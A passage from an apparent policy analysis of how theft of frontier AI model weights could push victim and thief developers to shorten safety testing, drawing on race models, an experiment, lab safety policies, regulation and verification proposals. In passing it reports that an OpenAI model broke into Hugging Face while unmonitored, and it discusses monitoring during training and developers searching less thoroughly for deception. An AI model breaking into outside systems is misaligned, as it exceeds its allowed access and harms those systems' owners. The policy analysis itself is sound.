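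Nobody has measured b or d for AI developers, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show why it matters how strongly each side responds, not only whether it does. The loop matters only if both sides respond. If b is 0.8 but d is only 0.1, the victim's total cut is 9% larger than its initial one. A criminal group that never meant to test has a d of zero, so there is no loop, however much the theft frightens the victim.

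A victim might instead test more when the thief tests less, for instance because it thinks an accident by the thief would bring strict regulation and wants to be ready. If b is −0.5 and d is 0.5, the victim ends up cutting only 0.8 months.

The loop also takes time. A model stolen by a close rival may stay ahead of the rival's own models for only three to five and a half months, and each side needs weeks to notice the other's actions and change its plans. With responses of 0.8, one response from the thief and one from the victim produce a cut of 1.64 months, instead of the 2.78 months from the full loop. But a developer that predicts the other's reactions can make the whole cut immediately.

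### People in a simulated race

The most direct evidence on how people respond comes from an online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 units and a Safe move earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6.

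From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything they had earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had sometimes played Safe. Tied players also faced this risk, but losers didn't.

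The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% (55.8% of the time) as when it was 90% (56.4%). Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

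The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% risk is surprising given the theory behind the experiment. In Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), simulated players copy whichever strategy scores best. If the race is short and Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, they settle on Unsafe when the risk is below about 78% and on Safe when it is higher. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off playing Safe but end up playing Unsafe anyway. Real players seem to have given the risk much less attention.

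The players paid more attention to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they hadn't predicted. They found that when a player had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that averages over all players, the factor is 2.3 to 2.4.

Someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would therefore play it about 65–70% of the time after the rival plays Unsafe. Very roughly, that corresponds to values of 0.15 to 0.2 for b and d, which would make the total change only 2–4% larger than the initial one. So the players did follow each other into unsafe choices, but not strongly enough for a small cut in safety to grow into a large one.

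The response may be weaker still. In the researchers' preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the factor is only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). But allowing for that level could hide some of the effect, because the researchers matched the pairs at random, so a pair's level may come partly from the players copying each other. None of these results proves that one player's move caused the other's.

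### What the experiment implies for a victim

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a fifth to a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play it again.

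By these estimates, losing a two-step lead multiplies a careful victim's odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.6 to 1.8. That is almost as large as the effect of one Unsafe move by its rival. A victim that was already cutting corners wouldn't cut more of them just because it lost its lead.

However, no player in the game lost a lead to theft. A lead shrank only when the leader played Safe and the rival played Unsafe, and then by half a step at a time. A theft removes months of lead at once, before the thief has decided anything about testing. The victim may also see the break-in as hostile and respond more strongly than a player who only saw a competitor speed up.

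Recklessness in the game also endangered only the reckless player, and a careful player could avoid all risk by finishing just behind. If a careless thief could cause a disaster that also ruined the victim, being careful or coming second would no longer keep the victim safe. The victim might ask for a joint pause, or hurry to win before the thief could use its next model. Han and colleagues report that their simulated players behave the same way when setbacks are shared, but the experiment didn't test this with people.

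War games allow players more varied responses. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies. In a 2025 article in *Futures*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what facilitators had learned from running the game. Facilitators' impressions can suggest how players might react to a theft, but to measure its effect on safety, facilitators would have to compare similar games with and without a theft.

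### How strongly rational rivals would respond

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding luck. Each side's performance k is still its capability minus its safety level s, but the better performer doesn't always win. The victim's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−m(k_v − k_t)))

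where k_v is the victim's performance and k_t the thief's. The number m, called decisiveness, measures how much a small advantage matters. A side whose performance is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time if m is 5, and 99% of the time if m is 50. If m is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues don't discuss model theft, though one of their cases covers a world in which espionage lets each side know the other's capability. In that case, their equations imply a best choice for each side. The victim weighs the benefit of a little more safety against the lower chance of winning, and chooses

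s_v = (1 − e)s_t + 1/(m(1 − p))

where s_v and s_t are the two safety levels and e is enmity, as before. If the thief becomes less careful, the victim does too. Once the effect on p is included, b is 1 − e(1 − p) and d is 1 − ep for small changes, as long as neither side has reached complete safety.

If the two sides are level, each wins half the time, and b and d are both 1 − e/2. An enmity of 1 therefore gives the 0.5 used in the illustration above, and an enmity of 0.4 gives the 0.8. Less hostile rivals react more strongly because a side with low enmity doesn't much mind a careful rival winning but will take more risks to stop a careless one. A side with an enmity of 1 gets nothing from a rival's victory, however careful the rival is. Less hostile rivals still choose higher safety levels overall.

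Theft also makes the thief more capable, which works against the loop. A side that is behind has to take risks to have any chance of winning, but once it has almost caught up, it can be more careful. The table applies the equations to the earlier example, in which enmity is 0.8 and a theft reduces the victim's lead from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Victim's safety level | Thief's safety level | Chance of disaster |
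|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 → 0.45 | 0.37 → 0.39 | 32% → 57% |
| 20 | 0.67 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 37% → 85% |
| Infinite | 0.75 → 0.125 | 0.15 → 0.025 | 25% → 87.5% |

The victim cuts safety in every row, but the thief does so only when a small advantage matters a lot. With m at 20, the victim's safety level falls to 0.17. It would have fallen only to 0.23 if the thief had stayed at its old level, so the thief's cut makes the victim's cut about 14% larger. With m at 6, there is no downward loop because the thief becomes slightly more careful.

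So people who disagree about whether the pressures compound may be disagreeing about how much a short lead is worth. m is high if a developer two months ahead can gain a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner fears, and much lower if several companies can make money from similar models.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but after a real theft both sides may be running a dangerous AI model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level count as well, each side has less reason to be careful, because its own care removes only part of the risk. If the two safety levels count equally, enmity is 0.8 and neither side knows its own or the other's capability, both sides choose a safety level 40% lower than when only the winner's counts. This applies unless they were already at complete safety.

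### When the thief was already cutting corners

A theft could also make the thief more careful, because the thief would no longer need to gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this possibility in a working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, each state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states, and each considers it worse than losing the race.

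They find that a close race can be more dangerous or less dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance of winning, the trailing state doesn't deploy a risky version until it catches up. A theft that helps it catch up therefore makes the race more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it is already cutting safety because that is its only chance of winning. Catching up through theft then lowers the risk of disaster because the trailing state can afford to wait.

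In an example with an enmity of 0.3, each state deploys its most powerful version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the states can hold back while one is ahead, but both deploy their most powerful version once they are level, so a theft would end the restraint on both sides. Above 20%, they can avoid the most dangerous deployments even when level. These are the safest outcomes the model allows, but for some values it also allows more dangerous ones.

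In the model, even a victim without greed or pride has a reason to hurry. If it expects the thief to deploy recklessly, it may deploy early itself, because winning would end the race before the thief can cause a disaster. The thief may reason the same way about the victim, in which case each side takes a risk partly to stop the other from taking one.

The theoretical model fits a theft of research secrets better than a theft of weights. In it, a state must learn more about the technology before it can deploy a more powerful version, and that knowledge also makes deployment safer. Stolen weights give the thief a powerful AI system without the victim's understanding of its faults. A thief that catches up this way could be more dangerous than a rival that catches up by doing the research, even if the thief is no more reckless.

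### Whether the victim knows

A victim can't react to a theft it never learns about, so the loop works only if the victim detects the theft or sees its results.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country might enter a confrontation unaware that a rival's secret cyberattacks have already compromised its systems. But a victim's ignorance of the theft could at first help protect its safety testing, because it would feel no new pressure to rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and kept its programme secret. Its rivals didn't know how far it had got, so the bomb didn't set off a race.

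The benefit may not last. A rival can build up a lead while its work stays hidden, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the victim may panic when it discovers that lead.

The thief's visible use of the stolen model can start the loop even if the victim never discovers the theft. Suppose a rival that was six months behind suddenly offers a model as good as the victim's. The victim will respond to the competition even without knowing the model was stolen. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this kind of surprise to Sputnik. The United States had not treated its satellite programme as urgent, but gave it priority after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An attempt in December failed, but the country put its first satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik.

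Knowing about the theft might even calm the victim. If it knows that the rival copied the weights and has few chips, it can expect to regain its lead with its next model. If it believed instead that the rival had caught up through its own research, it would have to expect the rival's next model to match its own. But discovering the theft could also convince the victim's government that the two countries are in a race, as it does in AI 2027.

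A false alarm could have the same effect as a real theft. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as an example of a country rushing because it overestimates its rival. A developer that finds signs of a break-in but can't tell whether the intruder copied anything might likewise shorten its testing, even if its weights are safe.

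### Whether each side can see the other's testing

Even a victim that knows about the theft will probably have to guess how long the thief is testing, particularly if the thief uses the model only internally. In the example at the start of this section, the victim tests for 3.33 months if it can see that the thief is testing for 2.67 months. If it can't see this and assumes the thief does no testing, it tests for only two months. If the thief can follow the victim's testing through the victim's published system cards, the thief also cuts its testing to two months.

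This result can occur without any back-and forth between the two sides. The victim bases its whole cut on a guess, and the thief gains nothing by testing longer in secret. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, which would make such guesses more common. A victim may also wrongly believe the thief is being careful and keep its own tests long, but then it can't respond when the thief cuts corners.

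The experiment showed players each other's previous move, their position in the race and the risk they had built up. Real developers know far less about a rival's internal tests. The players' responses therefore show how people react to unsafe behaviour they can see. A victim that only suspects such behaviour could react more weakly or more strongly.

### Whether retaliation makes the thief hurry

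The thief's response may depend more on what it expects the victim's government to do. For a thief six and a half months behind, two months of testing would take 36% of the time left after set-up. If it expects a cyberattack to shut down its computers three months after set-up, the same tests would take 67% of those three months. A threat meant to punish the theft could therefore make the thief use the model sooner.

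Retaliation can take away the chips needed to run the stolen weights, even though it can't remove every copy of them. If that slows the thief enough, the victim has less reason to hurry. A failed attack, like the American ones on DeepCent in AI 2027, could leave the victim under the same pressure as before and give the thief another reason to rush.

The threat also gives the thief another reason to keep the model to itself. The victim would then see less of the thief's work and be more likely to assume the thief was doing no testing.

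## What the victim can promise alone or with its domestic rivals

A developer could promise to keep testing properly even if someone steals its model, but this promise is easier to make than to keep. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for three months before using it internally. With a six-month lead, it can do so and stay ahead, but if a theft cuts the lead to one month, the tests will leave it two months behind the thief.

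If each month behind costs the developer $500 million, keeping the promise cost nothing before the theft and costs $1 billion after it. Even a developer that made the promise sincerely will be tempted to break it unless fines, lawsuits, departing staff and lost trust would cost more. A promise should therefore be judged by what the developer has agreed to do once it loses its lead.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

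Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its promises to delay a model now depend on what competitors do. The table lists the promises about competitors in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The last column is an inference from their wording.

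| Situation | Anthropic's promise | After a theft by a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Lapses once Anthropic believes its lead is no longer significant |
| Every competitor with such a model demonstrably has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Lapses unless the thief can show that it is careful |
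| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Stays in force |

The first two promises cover only "highly capable" models, by which Anthropic means models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If someone stole a weaker model, neither promise would have applied even before the theft. The first promise would lapse in the case Aschenbrenner most fears, the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself.

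Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant. American rivals could also keep the first promise from ever applying, since it requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor with such a model. Even if OpenAI and Google both provided it, one secretive thief would still release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic probably doesn't mean "competitor" to include criminal groups, so a theft by one might leave both promises in force.

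Some commitments don't depend on rivals. Anthropic plans to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its current ones, and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can pause even when the policy doesn't require it, but a victim under pressure needs a reason to do so.

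Anthropic can also change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period. It made four revisions between April and July 2026, most of them small.

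### Why Anthropic made its promises conditional

Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company accepts that this hasn't happened yet.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A theft would strengthen this incentive. A victim that must stop if it finds deception, but has too much to lose by stopping, may search for it less thoroughly. A strict promise to pause could therefore weaken the tests it relies on, unless someone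 else runs them.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people responsible for the change, says Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also says Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in the comments that the old text clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had wanted one.

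Both have a point. The old promise was always weaker than it looked, but a victim that dropped it after a theft would have visibly backed down. Under the new policy, a victim that stops delaying because it has lost its lead is doing what it said it would do.

The worry about careless rivals is most convincing just after a theft, when one of them may have the same model. But the thief still has to build the next model, and a thief with few chips probably couldn't take over the field during a three-month pause unless the stolen model greatly sped up its research.

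### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has a narrower exception. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

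OpenAI doesn't mention theft in this exception, but a company or state laboratory running a stolen OpenAI model might qualify as another developer. Two of the conditions would then provide little protection. If the thief had removed the safeguards, OpenAI could argue that the risk was already high and that weakening the safeguards on its own copy would add little. OpenAI could also easily remain more careful than a thief with no safeguards.

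The need for confirmation is more useful because it would stop a victim from invoking the exception when it only suspects a theft or can't see how the thief is using the model. The public admission would also warn customers, staff and regulators.

The exception applies to safeguards, but a hurried victim could cut its testing without invoking the exception. OpenAI requires automated tests before it deploys a model that might cross a danger threshold, including when the deployment is an important AI agent that only its own staff use. But it sets no minimum testing time, and an internal advisory group decides whether to order slower work such as expert attacks on the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the attention to internal deployment but says the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards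 work.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI hadn't monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

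In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for three stages. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse at release. A victim could keep up monitoring more easily than a pause, because monitoring takes computing power but lets work continue.

Google DeepMind made a more conditional commitment in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A thief without safeguards could give it a reason not to adopt the measures, even if the thief had stolen the model from someone else.

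### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

The victim gives up less by making a promise if its domestic rivals make it too. If one testing rule bound all the American laboratories, the victim wouldn't lose customers to the others while it finished its tests.

Gan models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He compares restraint by one laboratory with a rule for all three. In his model, this period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing power they devote to capability research.

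The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are scenario inputs, not estimates, so the 69 months is also only illustrative. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that each laboratory chooses to spend half its computing power on capability research. The model is therefore not evidence of how hard real laboratories race.

The 69-month rule is also extreme, since it cuts that research to 0.06% of computing power. A common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months would allow 7.7% and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

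The next table shows what happens when one of the three laboratories limits itself and the others respond. The last column, calculated from Gan's formulas, gives that laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize if there is no catastrophe. If none of them limits itself, each has a 33% chance.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance of catastrophe if the limit binds all three | Its chance of the prize if it acts alone |
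|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

Acting alone, one of the three laboratories achieves 27–30% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring, slightly less than an equal one-third share. Its rivals also slow down a little in these cases. So the model doesn't support the claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. But Gan assumes that all three laboratories spend the same share on safety, so he can't test what happens when the most careful one stops.

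The last column shows why a laboratory might still refuse. A limit of 10% puts it about ten months behind its rivals and cuts its chance of the prize from 33% to 19%, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk.

A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold either, because each could gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. In Gan's main case, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added together) by at least 0.083. That is about 33 times the reduction the three would require if they acted together, which is 0.0025. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing laboratory still requires about seven times the reduction that the three would together.

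If the thief were Chinese, a rule for American laboratories would stop the victim's domestic rivals from overtaking it during its tests, but it wouldn't stop the thief. Every American laboratory would then have a reason to ask for an exemption. If the thief were another American company, the rule would cover both the thief and the victim.

### The White House accord

American companies already have a joint promise about safety. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to set up:

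- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that each company still gains as much from speeding up, so the accord won't slow the race. The audits could lower the risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety, but the companies don't have to publish the results.

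A victim could keep all four parts of the accord and still cut its testing from three months to one. The auditor might object, but the victim wouldn't have promised to wait.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could include a minimum testing time. Competition law might be an obstacle, since the agreement would affect when rivals' products reach the market. Gan argues for treating agreements on safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

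### Rules that leave the developer less choice

Laws can add penalties for breaking a promise, and outsiders can make a breach harder to hide. But the government that wrote the laws may want to relax them after a theft.

| Device | Does it cover internal use? | Could a government waive it after a theft? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes, mostly through planning and disclosure | Yes, if the state amended its law or Congress overrode it |
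| EU AI Act | Only partly | The EU could, but the American government couldn't |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they can see internal systems | Yes, by restricting their access |
| Safety cases before training continues | Yes | Yes, if it controls the standard |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of the $1 billion cost of keeping the promise in the example above. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

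The developers write these frameworks themselves, so if one included an exception for a lost lead, the promise California enforces would no longer apply after a theft. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its voluntary policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code of practice. A company could break its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

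The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them against intruders. These duties depend mainly on whether the developer puts the model on the European market. An American victim could therefore postpone its European release and rush to use the model in its own research.

Governments may be willing to waive safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that many already believe they must give up oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China, but it didn't become law. Earlier that year, Vice President Vance warned a Paris summit against excessive regulation and accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their militaries. A theft from an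 American laboratory would give people making this argument a powerful new example.

Abiri replies that dropping safety rules to gain speed doesn't produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread quickly. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Theft is one way capabilities spread, so it supports his point, but officials who expect the next few months to be decisive may want the speed anyway.

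Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could notice cuts to internal tests that nobody else would see. The access to internal systems that Kaplan calls for would allow this. But the evaluators couldn't make the company wait unless a contract or law gave them that power.

Under Anthropic's current arrangements for outside review, a victim with a one-month lead could make its decision before the reviewers' comments arrived. Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes eventually to finish these reviews before the board's own, but doesn't yet require this. Reviewers are allowed to criticise Anthropic publicly but can't disclose national security matters, which could include much of what they learned about a theft.

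The government could also require everyone with access to the model to have a security clearance, as it does in *AI 2027*. That would shut out evaluators who lack a clearance just when the victim was most likely to cut its tests. Clearing some evaluators before a theft would avoid this.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer can't continue training until an independent assessor accepts its case, it gains little by skipping tests, because it needs the results to persuade the assessor. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make safety cases and whether those cases are good enough.

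Gan draws on a worked example by the group behind *AI 2027*, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. The group judges that this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The main weakness is that the government can also raise the limit it sets.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to applications of existing AI. Because the thresholds depend on danger, losing its lead wouldn't by itself exempt a company from the rule. But IFP also wants to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and a rule that binds the victim but not a foreign thief would do that.

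### Security as a commitment

Some people think the best commitment is to prevent the theft. A developer strengthens its security while its lead is long enough to absorb the delay, and if the defences hold, it can keep its promise to test properly with little competitive disadvantage.

Companies have promised less than this would require. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It thinks this would probably take about level 4 on RAND's scale. Reports in December put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Anthropic recommends level 4 for the whole industry, but its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, which it had started by April 2026.

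In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly change the risk. Its reasoning was about weapons misuse and sabotage by AI systems, but a single insider working for a rival state could still wipe out the company's lead.

Cooperation at home could make security easier. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights, so they could concentrate on outsiders. IFP wants the Defense Department, intelligence agencies and the government's AI standards centre to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Developers would then have less to work out by themselves.

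Security doesn't protect a lead against a rival that catches up through its own research, and a secure developer may still hurry because of competitors at home. Its defences may also fail, so it needs a promise it can keep even after a theft. It could make that promise easier to keep by preparing tests and evaluators while it has time to spare. If that preparation cut the necessary testing from three months to one, a victim with a one-month lead could finish the tests without falling behind the thief.

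## What the victim and the thief could promise each other

A victim that keeps testing while the thief hurries may fall behind, so it would want the thief to promise to test too. But the victim has just learned that the thief breaks rules when it benefits from doing so, and the thief may deny having the model at all. The thief also can't convincingly give the weights back, because it could return one copy or delete it in front of witnesses and still keep another.

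Any promise therefore has to be about what each side does next, such as which models it runs, where it runs them and how it tests them first. Covering every model above a certain level of capability, wherever the model came from, would help because the thief could then accept the promise without admitting the theft.

Companies have settled disputes this way. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber over files that a former Waymo engineer had taken. A year later Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information, without admitting that it had used any. Waymo could have gone back to court if Uber broke the promise. The United States and China have no court that could enforce a promise between them, and a criminal group that nobody can find can't make a believable one. A theft between two states, or between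 developers whose governments will take responsibility for them, is a difficult case but might still be solvable.

### A slowdown that both sides can check

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

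Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can, as a victim would expect of a thief. The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so the governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.

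They then look for existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments use sales records to trace many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of all existing chips. Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's inspectors install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. The governments set a ceiling on how capable AI models may be and raise it for both countries at the same time.

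According to Alexander, the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. A model stolen by a close rival stays ahead of the rival's own models for only about three to five and a half months once it is set up. If the two governments started work on verification after the theft, getting the equipment ready would take two to eight times as long as the thief's advantage lasted. A verified slowdown could help only if the equipment was ready before the theft, or if the stolen model was so far ahead that it stayed useful for years.

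Even a working agreement wouldn't remove the stolen copy. Inspectors can count chips, but the weight files fit on a few disks and are easy to hide. The thief could run the copy on the 1.5% of chips that the inspectors missed. If a country had a million AI chips, that would be 15,000, slightly fewer than DeepSeek's head said he could get from Huawei. So few chips probably couldn't train a frontier model, but a thief could use them to do a lot of hacking.

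A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a similar problem. If both governments learned of a method so efficient that either could run superintelligent AI in secret, each would have to hold back while knowing that the other could cheat undetected. That would take much more fear of the technology than signing the original deal. A thief with a stolen model can already cheat this way, although a 2026 model is much less dangerous than the AI the commenter had in mind.

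Plan A partly addresses this problem. The stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until the ceiling reaches its level, because models built under the ceiling are available to everyone and the thief can then openly use one just as good. The AI Futures Project also calculates that a country would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage from its hidden chips. The licensed data centres would make another theft much harder, because their outside connections would be so slow that copying the weights would take decades.

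It's less clear that the two sides would sign. In the scenario, China agrees partly because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie. A thief that has just caught up needs that tie less, unless it is short of chips and expects to fall behind again. The victim's government would have to accept a tie with the country that had just robbed it. Plan A avoids some of this problem by assuming that American leaders make only good decisions.

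The agreement could also collapse later. Alexander gives the example of the series of nuclear treaties that ended with New START, which lasted for decades but broke down over Ukraine. If inspectors discovered an old theft several years into the slowdown, the victim's government might well leave the agreement.

### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an arrangement that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country close to dominating AI endangers its rivals whether its project succeeds or gets out of control, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project. They could start by secretly interfering with training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every country expects this,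 none gains much by rushing.

A threat like this might restrain a thief or make it hurry, depending on whether the thief can avoid the attack by behaving well. For example, a thief six and a half months behind has five and a half months of use after set-up, or three and a half if it tests the model for two months first. Each month of use is worth 1. The victim's government may attack three months after set-up and end the thief's use of the model. The thief would then lose two and a half months of use whether or not it had tested.

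Let q be the chance of an attack if the thief skips its tests, and r the chance if it does them. Skipping is worth 5.5 − 2.5q and testing is worth 3.5 − 2.5r, so the thief does at least as well by testing if

2.5(q − r) ≥ 2

or q − r ≥ 0.8. The threat works only if skipping the tests makes an attack at least 80 percentage points more likely. If the government would attack in either case, q equals r and the thief has no reason to test. If the attack also destroyed chips worth another 5.5 to the thief, a difference of 25 points would be enough.

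One objection is that the victim's government can't see whether the thief is testing the stolen model, so it can't make an attack depend on that. Supporters can reply that the threat is meant to deter large projects, which are easier to see. Training a successor to the stolen model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, and spies and satellites can detect both. A threat to destroy that data centre might stop the thief from racing to build the next model, even if it doesn't make the thief test the stolen one.

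The thief can make the same threat against the victim. A victim that expects sabotage if it tries to rebuild a decisive lead has a reason to slow down too, and might use the time for testing. But either side could spread out its chips, hide them, or try to finish before the attack. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war, which makes the threat hard to believe. A threat of secret interference is more believable, but the interference could damage a model in ways its owner doesn't notice and make it more dangerous.

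### Sharing the prize

If losing the race were less terrible, neither side would take such large risks to win it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. That money would go to the public good, but a similar promise could give a rival a stake in the winner's success.

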